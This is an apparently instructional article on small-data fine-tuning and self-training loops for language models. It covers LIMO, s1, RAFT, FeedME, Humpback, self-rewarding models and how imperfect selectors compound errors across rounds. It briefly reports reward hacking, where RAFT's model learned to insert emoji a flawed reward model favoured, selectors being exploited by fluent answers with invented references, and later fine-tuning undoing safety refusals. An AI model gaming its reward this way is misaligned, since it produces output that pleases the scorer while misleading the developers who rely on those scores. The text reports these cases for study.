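On their own, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and LoRA parameters among the longest.

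This strongly supports the hypothesis as the researchers define it, because half a kilobyte is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from scratch. It also explains why Raghavendra and colleagues saw no early plateau, since a model may need very little information to reach a decent score but much more to reach an excellent one. Raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 280 times as long, and the longest programs brought no substantial improvement beyond that.

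The definition doesn't say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree. It also doesn't count the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew their mathematics examples from a collection of 395,000 and searched over many settings, so the figure of 151 kilobytes doesn't show how much data a team needs to collect.

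They then compared versions of two smaller models from different stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% before any training and 67.6% after pretraining, so pretraining made strong performance reachable. Reaching 67.6% still took a program of about 625 kilobytes. For SmolLM3 3B, scores kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had little effect for either model.

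The much shorter programs support the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But post-training also raised SmolLM3's score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which favours the critics' view that later training improves ability too. Both models had seen GSM8K's training problems during post-training, which may explain part of both effects.

### Small reasoning datasets

Two projects from 2025 suggest that fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model much better at difficult mathematics, and so can change more than tone and layout. *LIMO* (2025) applied LIMA's "less is more" idea to reasoning, and s1 used 1,000 difficult and varied problems with long worked solutions, known as reasoning traces. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that a small, carefully chosen set of traces can bring out strong reasoning, and mentions similar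 results in medicine.

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so a judge's taste can't explain these gains. The traces show the model how to restate a problem and work through it at length before answering, though they probably don't teach much new mathematics. A model that already knows the mathematics can apply this habit to new problems, but a weak base model has less to draw on. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the base models that were better at a task stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data.

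These datasets may also depend indirectly on reinforcement learning. Many traces come from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so the smaller model imitates reasoning that this training helped to produce.

Choosing traces is expensive because some are as long as 91,000 tokens, and common filters pay another model to rate the difficulty of each problem. Jin and colleagues need only the beginning of each trace:

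1. They add random noise to the base model's parameters until its loss on the first 100 tokens is two to three times as high as before. These tokens usually restate the problem, and the loss tends to be higher for difficult ones.
2. They split the traces from each source into an easy and a difficult group by this loss, and discard the easy group.
3. They group the remaining traces by their losses on the first 1,000 tokens, measured with several altered versions of the model, and sample across the groups for variety.

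This method beat existing filters by up to 1.7% while using 91% fewer tokens, in tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical and mathematical traces. Xia and colleagues found that scores on other tests differed by more than this between random draws, so the token savings are a stronger argument for the method than the higher score.

### Factual accuracy after fine-tuning

Small datasets are least suited to teaching facts, and can damage what a model already knows. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama models on short factual questions about places, then tested them on other questions with nothing to look up. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

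The damage depended on what the model knew beforehand. Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% on the test after training on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, and 57.5% after training on the same number of facts that it had got right between a quarter and half of the time. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), training on the better-known half of a set of facts also gave MMLU scores 7% higher than training on the lesser-known half. The proposed reason is that training on unfamiliar facts leads the model to guess from the type of question and pay less attention to the person or place it asks about.

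In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated learning the task from learning new facts. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93% accuracy on the test facts. As it then learned the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When they trained it only on the questions it could already answer, accuracy ended at 96%.

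New facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random strings of characters replaced the invented names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples raised its AlpacaEval score from 38.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on known facts went from 82.0% to 79.5%. It had been higher partway through training, so the final model was 7.4 points below the best accuracy in any of the runs. Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies:

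- **Training only the attention layers**, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. Factual accuracy rose to 86.0%, but the AlpacaEval score was lower, at 47.2%. In the earlier experiment, this method also stopped the model from learning new facts.
- **Self-distillation**, which adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a copy saved early in training. Factual accuracy rose to 85.2% and the AlpacaEval score to 52.3%. This method still allows the model to learn new facts.

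A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may still know the fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that the model may recognise the right answer but fail to produce it, or may word it in a way the test doesn't accept.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but supplying them in the prompt may work better. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and wrote questions that required combining an event with another fact. To answer one, the model had to name the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. A version of the model already trained on multi-step questions got 27 of the 100 right without any help. It got 55 right after fine-tuning on the events, and 71 when the prompt included the relevant event.

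### What to expect from a small dataset

A model can learn to refuse unsafe requests from a few examples, but it can also lose this behaviour quickly. An and Kim added to their set of answers a few refusals that described the unsafe request, and the resulting models refused about as often as models trained on full pairs. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can undo this kind of safety training. Their theory predicts that training on less varied data makes it easier to undo, and their experiments were consistent with this. Models that had lost the behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. A team that fine-tunes in several stages should include refusals in each stage and test them again at the end.

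The table gives rough expectations for a dataset of up to a few thousand examples:

| Goal | What to expect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Format | About 100 examples fix most errors. | Whether well-formatted answers are also correct |
| Tone | The model learns it quickly from consistent answers, and a prompt may be enough for single questions. | Whether a judge is rewarding tone over accuracy |
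| Refusals | The model learns to refuse obvious cases, but hidden harmful intent is harder. | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and all refusals again after further training |
| Dialogue | A few dozen conversations can help a model that struggles with follow-ups. | Follow-up questions, scored separately from first questions |
| New facts | The model learns them slowly and may get related facts wrong, so it is better to put them in the prompt. | Facts the base model knew before training |
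| Hard skills | Gains can be large with a strong base model and full worked solutions, and more data usually helps further. | Problems with known answers, including some unlike the training examples |

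## Training a model on its own selected answers

A model that answers a request badly on one try may answer it well on another. Self-training therefore fine-tunes the model on the best of its own answers to make good answers more common. Developers need prompts and a selector, which is whatever decides which answers to keep, but nobody has to write the answers.

### The loop

The starting point is a model that already gives acceptable answers some of the time, usually after SFT on human-written examples. One round has four steps:

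1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. Sample *K* answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score the answers with the selector, and keep either the best one for each prompt or all those that pass.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

The next round starts with new prompts and the new model, and the loop ends when scores on held-out prompts stop rising. Steps 2 and 3 together are called rejection sampling. People, a reward model, a test or the model itself can select the answers.

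The early versions used problems with checkable answers, and *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes several of them. In STaR (2022), the model writes one solution to each problem, and the solutions that reach the right final answer become the next training set. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) samples many solutions per problem and adds the correct ones to the original human-written set, but only once. ReST-EM (2023) samples many solutions per problem and repeats the process.

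### How many answers to sample

Suppose a model answers a prompt acceptably with probability *p*, and the selector never makes a mistake. The chance that *K* samples include at least one acceptable answer is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If 30% of answers are acceptable, four samples include at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, so about a quarter of the prompts produce no acceptable answer to train on. The last column of the table gives a limit on how much one round can change the model, as explained below.

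| *K* | At least one acceptable answer, *p* = 30% | At least one acceptable answer, *p* = 5% | Limit on movement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 99.7% | 56% | 1.84 |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 81% | 2.50 |

If a model has a 30% chance of answering each prompt acceptably, four samples per prompt produce an acceptable answer for about 76% of the prompts. The share is lower if some prompts are harder than others. If the model succeeds 55% of the time on half the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest, the average is still 30%, but four samples produce an acceptable answer for only 57% of the prompts, and most of the prompts left without one are hard. It therefore makes sense to sample more answers to hard prompts. For a 95% chance of an acceptable answer, a prompt with a 30% success rate needs nine samples and one with a 5% success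 rate needs 59.

*K* also controls how strongly a round pushes the model towards the selector's preferences. Picking the best of *K* answers creates a new distribution over answers. The usual measure of its distance from the old one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over answers from the new distribution. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats.

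To find the limit, let *u* be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *K*, its density is $Ku^{K-1}$, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of log *u* under this density is −1/*K*, so the divergence is

$$\log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

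Ties between answers can only lower the KL divergence. For *K* = 4, its limit is log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, so a selected answer is typically about 1.9 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. No answer can become more than four times as likely, so one that the model gives once in 1,000 tries can rise to at most four in 1,000. A single round with a small *K* therefore makes existing good answers more frequent and hardly introduces new ones.

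The limit applies to the selected data. Many passes through a few kept answers can move the model further.

A team with a reliable selector can choose *K* mainly by the first two columns, making it large enough that most prompts have a usable answer. A large *K* is riskier with an unreliable selector, because more samples mean more chances of finding a bad answer with a high score. Doubling *K* also doubles the compute needed for generation and raises the limit by less than 0.7 nats.

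### RAFT: selecting with a reward model

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the loop to train an assistant, with a reward model selecting the answers. They started with LLaMA-7B and a public dataset of 112,000 preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the pairs. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 75% of the time.

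Each round used 2,048 prompts. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the best one went into the training set. At 32 answers per prompt, a round produced 65,536 answers and kept 2,048. The researchers then trained the current model on the selected answers for two passes and started the next round. The reward stopped rising after 10 to 12 rounds.

The average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29. The answers people preferred in the original dataset averaged 1.87, and a model trained with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, reached 2.08. The same reward model was used to select the training answers and score the results, so these scores needed an outside check. Seven people compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT's answer in 66 cases and PPO's in 14. RAFT's lead was narrower, at 44 to 32, against a PPO model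 with a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point.

The comparison has some weaknesses. RAFT's answers were longer, averaging 156 tokens against 128 for the first PPO model. PPO needed four models in memory at once, so the researchers could train only small added matrices, whereas with RAFT they loaded one model at a time and trained all the parameters. The results are better evidence that the loop works than that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

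Increasing *K* helped slightly. In runs at a slightly lower temperature, the final rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 with 8, 16 and 32 samples. Dong and colleagues point out that the maximum possible gain in average reward from picking the best of *K* grows only with the square root of log *K*, so going from 8 to 32 samples raises that maximum by 29%. Training took about seven hours with 32 samples and five with 8, because the larger *K* needed fewer rounds but not few enough to offset the time spent generating more answers.

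In an earlier version of the experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured answers with emoji and the # symbol, and the language model soon began putting them in random places. The researchers noticed that the selected answers had become less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected examples. A practical advantage of the loop is that every round produces a dataset people can read before the model trains on it.

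### Other choices at each step

A model learns little from prompts it always answers well, and prompts it never answers well add nothing to the training set. For reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the training signal is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. That method also learns from failures, so the result is only a rough guide for training only on selected answers.

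**Temperature.** This setting controls how random the sampling is, and at a lower temperature the model keeps more closely to its most likely tokens. Dong and colleagues tried three temperatures with *K* = 8:

| Temperature | Best of eight answers from the starting model | Single answers from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 |

A lower temperature gave slightly higher rewards but less varied answers. Raising *K* to 32 at a temperature of 1.0 kept the variety and raised the reward to 2.29, which more than made up for the loss. The researchers recommend the highest temperature at which the text still makes sense, combined with a larger *K*. At every temperature, the trained model's single answers scored below the best of eight from the starting model, so training captured only part of the benefit of selection.

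Training can use the best answer to each prompt or every answer above a quality threshold. Taking the best answer gives one example per prompt even when all the candidates are bad. If each answer has a 30% chance of being acceptable (*p*) and each prompt gets four candidates (*K*), 24% of the training set would be unacceptable. A threshold removes these examples but shifts the training set towards easy prompts. In the earlier set, where the success rate is 55% on half the prompts and 5% on the other half, the easy half would supply 92% of the accepted answers. Keeping at most one accepted answer per prompt reduces this to 84%.

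A threshold also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Dong and colleagues warn that they may not be, because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A single threshold could then favor answers to prompts that happen to score well. Ranking answers within each prompt avoids this, and a team can still drop the best answer if it is plainly bad.

A very high threshold can favour lucky results over reliable ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, simulated a choice between 100 options. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5 but often gave close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold at first helped single out the reliable option, but beyond a certain point it favoured options that occasionally gave almost 1, and the average reward fell below where it had started.

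Each round of fine-tuning can continue from the latest model, as in RAFT, or start again from the pretrained model, as in V-STaR. V-STaR still used the latest model to generate answers, and each round trained on all the correct solutions collected so far. Restarting takes more compute as the dataset grows, but damage from earlier training runs doesn't build up, and a team can undo a bad round by deleting its answers.

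Restarting doesn't undo the selection, because later answers still come from a model trained on answers selected earlier. If the model matches the selected answers exactly each time, three rounds with *K* = 4 can make an answer up to 64 times as likely, the same limit as for one round with *K* = 64.

**Examples from other sources.** If the model never answers a prompt acceptably, self-training can't supply an example for it, but a person can. V-STaR kept the original human-written solutions in the training set throughout. A stronger model can also supply examples, although this is no longer self-training. When Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 with its own selected answers and to 0.74 with selected answers from LLaMA-7B.

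### FeedME and the model mistaken for an RLHF model

OpenAI used a related method called FeedME to train text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that it sold to developers in 2022. Contractors rated the quality of model answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI then used SFT to train the model on human-written demonstrations and on the answers rated 7.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. FeedME is therefore only loosely self-training, since the model learned from several related models as well as its own earlier versions. OpenAI didn't say how those models had been trained or how many rounds it had run.

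For months, many people outside OpenAI believed that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. OpenAI offered the model under the name InstructGPT, and the InstructGPT paper described RLHF. A side note on OpenAI's website said that the models available to customers used a slightly different method, but few readers noticed it. In late 2022, a widely discussed essay blamed RLHF for the model's mode collapse, its tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. The essay's author had discussed the subject with dozens of people, and none had objected. Several people then told the author that the model had not gone through RLHF, and the author published a correction. OpenAI later released a list of its models, which confirmed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME.

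The correction suggests that SFT on highly rated answers can also make a model's output less varied. But if some of the rated answers came from RLHF models, text-davinci-002 may have learned to give less varied answers from them. Anyone outside OpenAI would need the training data to test this.

Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* had both models classify 250 restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the FeedME model was right 91.6% of the time and the PPO model 87.2%. Without examples, the PPO model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the FeedME model's. The PPO model also wrote summaries about 65% longer. Scale supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in the result, and the two models may have differed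 in more than the training method.

### Reinforcement learning under another name

The mix-up is easier to understand in light of the mathematics, because training on selected answers can be the same as reinforcement learning. Take one prompt *x* and a reward *R(y)* of 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. The model's success rate is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

Reinforcement learning tries to raise this number. Its gradient, called the policy gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is

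$$\nabla p(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Unacceptable answers have *R* = 0 and drop out of the sum. The acceptable ones have a total probability of *p*, so the sum equals *p* times an average over acceptable answers:

$$\nabla p(\theta) = p(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, R(y)=1\big]$$

The policy gradient equals the success rate times the gradient of SFT on the model's own successes. At a success rate of 30%, an SFT step therefore points in the same direction as a policy gradient step but is about 3.3 times as long, which a lower learning rate can offset. Russo proves this result and shows that a loop with fresh samples for every update is REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms.

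The match is exact only while the answers come from the current model, which stops being true after the first update. A sampling temperature other than 1 also breaks the match, as do hints in the prompt that help the model solve hard problems. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives an example of two correct answers that a model produces 1% and 4% of the time without hints, and 10% and 2% of the time with them. Training on the hinted samples without a correction is like giving the first answer a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 0.5. This can help if the model needs to learn the first answer, but the original aim was to reward both equally.

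The match also depends on how the loop weights prompts. If every accepted answer counts equally, easy prompts have more influence, just as they do when reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that averaging over the correct answers to each prompt, so that each prompt counts once however many of its answers pass, approximately maximises the logarithm of the success rate. The approximation improves with more samples. Under this objective, hard prompts matter more, because raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%.

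### A lower bound that loosens

In practice, developers make many updates between rounds. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what SFT does in that case. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that produced the answers. As long as it can produce every answer the new model can, the new model's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

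For any positive number *z*, *z* ≥ 1 + log *z*. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; p_{\text{old}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, R(y)=1\big] + \text{constant}$$

Apart from the constants, SFT on the successes maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. At the start of a round, the ratio is 1 and the two sides are equal. When an answer has become twice as likely, the ratio is 2, but the corresponding value in the bound is only 1.69. When it has become ten times as likely, the value is only 3.30. The bound therefore gets looser as the model moves away from the one that wrote the answers, and raising it guarantees less about the expected reward. Sampling again makes the two sides equal again, which is a good reason to repeat the loop. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also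 points out that the updated model produces more acceptable answers, so fewer samples are discarded.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers. The right one always gives a reward of 1, and the left one does so half the time. Choosing at random earns 0.75 on average. The successes include twice as many pulls on the right as on the left, so a model trained on them chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and earns about 0.83. Always choosing the right lever would earn 1. Repeating the loop with new samples doubles the odds of choosing the right lever each time, and the average reward rises to 0.90 and then 0.94.

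Progress can be much slower. Russo's example has two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, and the model would need about 110 rounds to choose the better option 90% of the time. Russo proves that exact imitation of the successes never lowers the success rate, and that a small improvement always goes with a small change in the model. If a round hardly changes the probability the model assigns to the kept answers, the team can expect little benefit from that round. Checking this doesn't require labelling any new answers.

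Both examples rely on chance in the reward, as when a rater accepts an answer on some days and rejects it on others. With a fixed test, which always gives the same result for the same answer, a model that exactly matched the distribution of accepted answers would never fail on the training prompts. Real models fall short because they learn from a limited number of samples and have to answer new prompts.

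Qin and Springenberg address this by giving each successful answer more weight as the model comes to favour it, which tightens the bound. In the lever example, the model learns to choose the right lever every time. Without a cap, the weights can grow until a few answers dominate the training. They also used the method to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 reasoning traces from s1. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT, a difference of three problems out of 30.

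### The discarded failures

The loop discards failed answers without training on them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training methods by where their answers come from, how those answers are rewarded, and how much weight each one gets. In SFT that weight is always 1, so a barely acceptable answer that is kept counts as much as an excellent one.

Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also ignores failures, as the derivation shows. Most practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward. At a success rate of 30%, a success then counts as 0.7 and a failure as −0.3, so the model learns directly to avoid failures. The baseline makes each update less noisy without changing the average direction of training, provided the samples come from the current model. With older samples, it changes what the model learns.

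Leaving out the failures makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that if a model keeps training on old failures with a negative weight, it can improve its objective without limit by making one of them ever less likely, until its output breaks down. SFT on successes avoids this problem, but it wastes samples, especially on hard prompts where most answers fail, and the model progresses more slowly before it needs new samples. The paper's method uses ordinary SFT for the successes and reduces the weight of each failure as that failure becomes less likely.

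V-STaR pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and uses DPO to train a second model, the verifier, on the pairs. The main model still learns only from correct solutions. When a user asks a question, the main model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. With Llama 2 models, this raised accuracy by 4% to 17% over earlier self-training and verification methods on mathematics and programming tests. Part of the gain over self-training alone comes from choosing among 64 solutions at test time, which takes much more computation than writing one.

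## Choosing who or what judges the answers

Self-training can work even when the selector makes mistakes. RAFT's reward model matched human preferences only about 75% of the time, and FeedME relied on contractors' ratings. Over several rounds, the kind of mistakes the selector makes matters as much as their frequency.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect selector

Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers is good, and the selector accepts a share *a* of the good answers and *b* of the bad ones. The share of good answers among those it accepts, *p′*, satisfies

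$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a selector accepts a fraction *a* of good answers and a fraction *b* of bad ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by *a*/*b*. With *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5. If 30 answers out of 100 are good, the selector accepts 27 good answers and 14 bad ones, so 66% of the training set is good. If the model learns to reproduce that mix exactly, a second round with the same selector raises the share to 90%.

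The quality of the training set depends only on the ratio between the selector's acceptance rates for good and bad answers. A selector that accepts 9% of good answers and 2% of bad ones produces a training set as good as one that accepts 90% and 20%, but a tenth of the size. When generating answers takes little compute, it makes sense to use a strict selector and sample more answers.

The figure of 90% assumes that the selector's errors are independent between rounds, so that a bad answer of a kind that got through once has only a 20% chance of getting through again. Suppose instead that the selector always accepts fluent answers with an invented reference and rejects every other bad answer. If these make up 14 of the 70 bad answers, the first round looks the same as before. In the second round, however, all the remaining bad answers are of the kind it accepts:

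| The selector's mistakes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random mistakes each round | 30% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| The same kinds of good and bad answer misjudged every time | 30% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| The same kind of bad answer accepted, and a random 10% of good answers rejected | 30% | 66% | 63% | 61% |

A good first round is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will go well. In the second row of the table, *b* rises from 20% to 100% after one round. A team can check each round by labelling a couple of hundred answers by hand and recalculating *a* and *b*.

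A selector that ranks answers can do more damage. Suppose 1% of answers have a flaw that makes them score higher than all others. If the team keeps the best of four answers in each round, the flaw appears in 4% of the selected answers after the first round, 15% after the second, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth. RAFT's early reward model favoured one such flaw, the use of emoji.

### Humpback: finding questions for existing answers

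A model can also act as its own selector. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used a model to select texts that people had written for the web. Their assistant, Humpback, learned from these texts as answers, and a model supplied the missing instructions:

1. They took 3,200 highly ranked human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations.
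2. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples in reverse, so that it predicted the instruction from the answer.
3. This model wrote an instruction for each of 502,133 passages from web pages.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in the normal direction and had it rate each new pair out of five.
5. They trained a better model on the original examples and the highest-rated pairs. It rated all the pairs again, and they trained the final model on its selection.

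The last selection contained 41,821 pairs, or 8% of the candidates. The 7-billion-parameter model kept improving as the researchers added selected web examples, but adding unselected ones did not improve it. The selected pairs alone were no better than the same number of original examples, but the two together were much better than either.

Li and colleagues also measured how good the selectors were. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs, of which 20% were good. The acceptance rates below follow from the precision and recall they report. The win rates, against DaVinci003, are for a small model trained on 100 selected pairs:

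| Selector | Good pairs accepted | Bad pairs accepted | Odds multiplied by | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the original examples | 9% | 3% | 3.1 | 35.7% |
| Model after one round | 44% | 10% | 4.3 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 3% | 29 | 41.0% |

Nearly half the pairs that the second model accepted were bad, yet training on its selections still helped. Each model rated the same original pool instead of filtering the previous selection, so the odds did not multiply from round to round. The first row is based on only about ten accepted pairs, and the win rates have standard errors of about three points.

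The 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of comparisons with DaVinci003, and LIMA won 62.7%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, with no correction for length, and the web texts selected to train Humpback were about 55% longer than the original answers. The Humpback paper also presents a wrong answer as an example of better mathematical reasoning. A man who jogs six miles in 45 minutes is moving at 8 miles per hour. The model trained on the original examples answered 4, and Humpback answered 13.33 in a neater layout.

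Improving candidate answers can work better than selecting among them. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite web passages as answers to the generated instructions. Llama-2-70B, trained on 51,200 examples, had a win rate of 87.4% with filtered passages, 90.5% with rewritten ones and 91.7% with passages that were both filtered and rewritten. Meta had trained the rewriting model with RLHF, so this is no longer self-training.

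### Self-rewarding: a model that judges its own answers

Humpback judged text that people had written, whereas *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers. The researchers first used SFT to teach the model both to answer and to judge. For answering, they used 3,200 examples from Open Assistant. To make the judging examples, they had a fine-tuned model explain and score answers that people had ranked, and kept 1,630 judgements that agreed with the human ranking.

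In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. Its instructions were to award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores tied. The new prompts came from Llama 2 Chat, so the process still relied partly on another model.

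| Round | Training | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on answers and judgements | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| 2 | DPO on 3,964 pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | DPO on 6,942 pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The last column shows how often the model ranked two answers the same way people did. The model trained on answers alone agreed with people 65.1% of the time, so the 1,630 judging examples improved the judge far more than the two rounds of DPO did. The wording of the scoring instructions also mattered. With Humpback's instructions, the answers-only model's agreement fell to 26.6%, worse than guessing.

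The win rates do not correct for answer length, and the average answer in round 3 was 2.3 times as long as in round 1. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the models to the SFT baseline, by a margin that grew in later rounds. But the gains were small on tasks with right and wrong answers. From round 1 to round 3, the MT-Bench score for mathematics, programming and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

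Yuan and colleagues also tried adding 11,254 of the model's answers that had scored five out of five to the data for ordinary SFT. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. The top score may have been a poor way to select answers. When the round 1 model gave an answer full marks, people had ranked that answer first only 41.5% of the time. Each prompt had 2.85 answers on average, so picking at random would be right at least 35% of the time. The model was much better at ranking two answers, and DPO uses that ranking.

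### Asking the same model several times

If a judge's mistakes are partly random, asking it repeatedly helps. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Passing one check multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.6. If a solution must pass five independent checks, 77% of correct solutions and 8% of wrong ones get through, so passing all five multiplies the odds by about ten. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, repeating the check doesn't help. Using different kinds of check is then more likely to catch the mistake.

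Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used both ideas to train Qwen3 models, which were already capable reasoners, on questions without reference answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each one through three checks:

- **Consistency.** The model guesses the question from the solution, then judges whether its guess matches the real question.
- **Facts.** It looks for errors of fact and logic.
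- **Correctness.** It judges whether the solution is right.

The model ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time to enter the training set. The researchers then trained the model on the accepted solutions with SFT. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on all six held-out tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3 | 46.0 |
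| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5 | 41.9 |

The abstract gives larger gains, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds up the gains on the two tests in each subject.

Without the checks, training on the model's own programs made it worse on both programming tests. Stronger checking generally helped if there were enough solutions to choose from, but with only one solution per question, repeating the checks five times could leave too little to train on. A single correctness check, also repeated five times, raised the mathematics scores by an average of 4.9 points, while the full set of checks raised them by 8.4. But the full set uses four times as many judging calls, so the difference may come partly from the extra strictness.

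The method takes a lot of compute, because each question can take eight calls to write solutions and 160 to check them. Without training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 on AIME and 45.3 on HMMT when all those calls were run on each test question. After training, it scored slightly higher with a single answer, so the developer can run the checks once, during training, instead of on every user's request. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained less and got slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps because it was too weak to write or recognise enough good solutions.

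### Training with no selector

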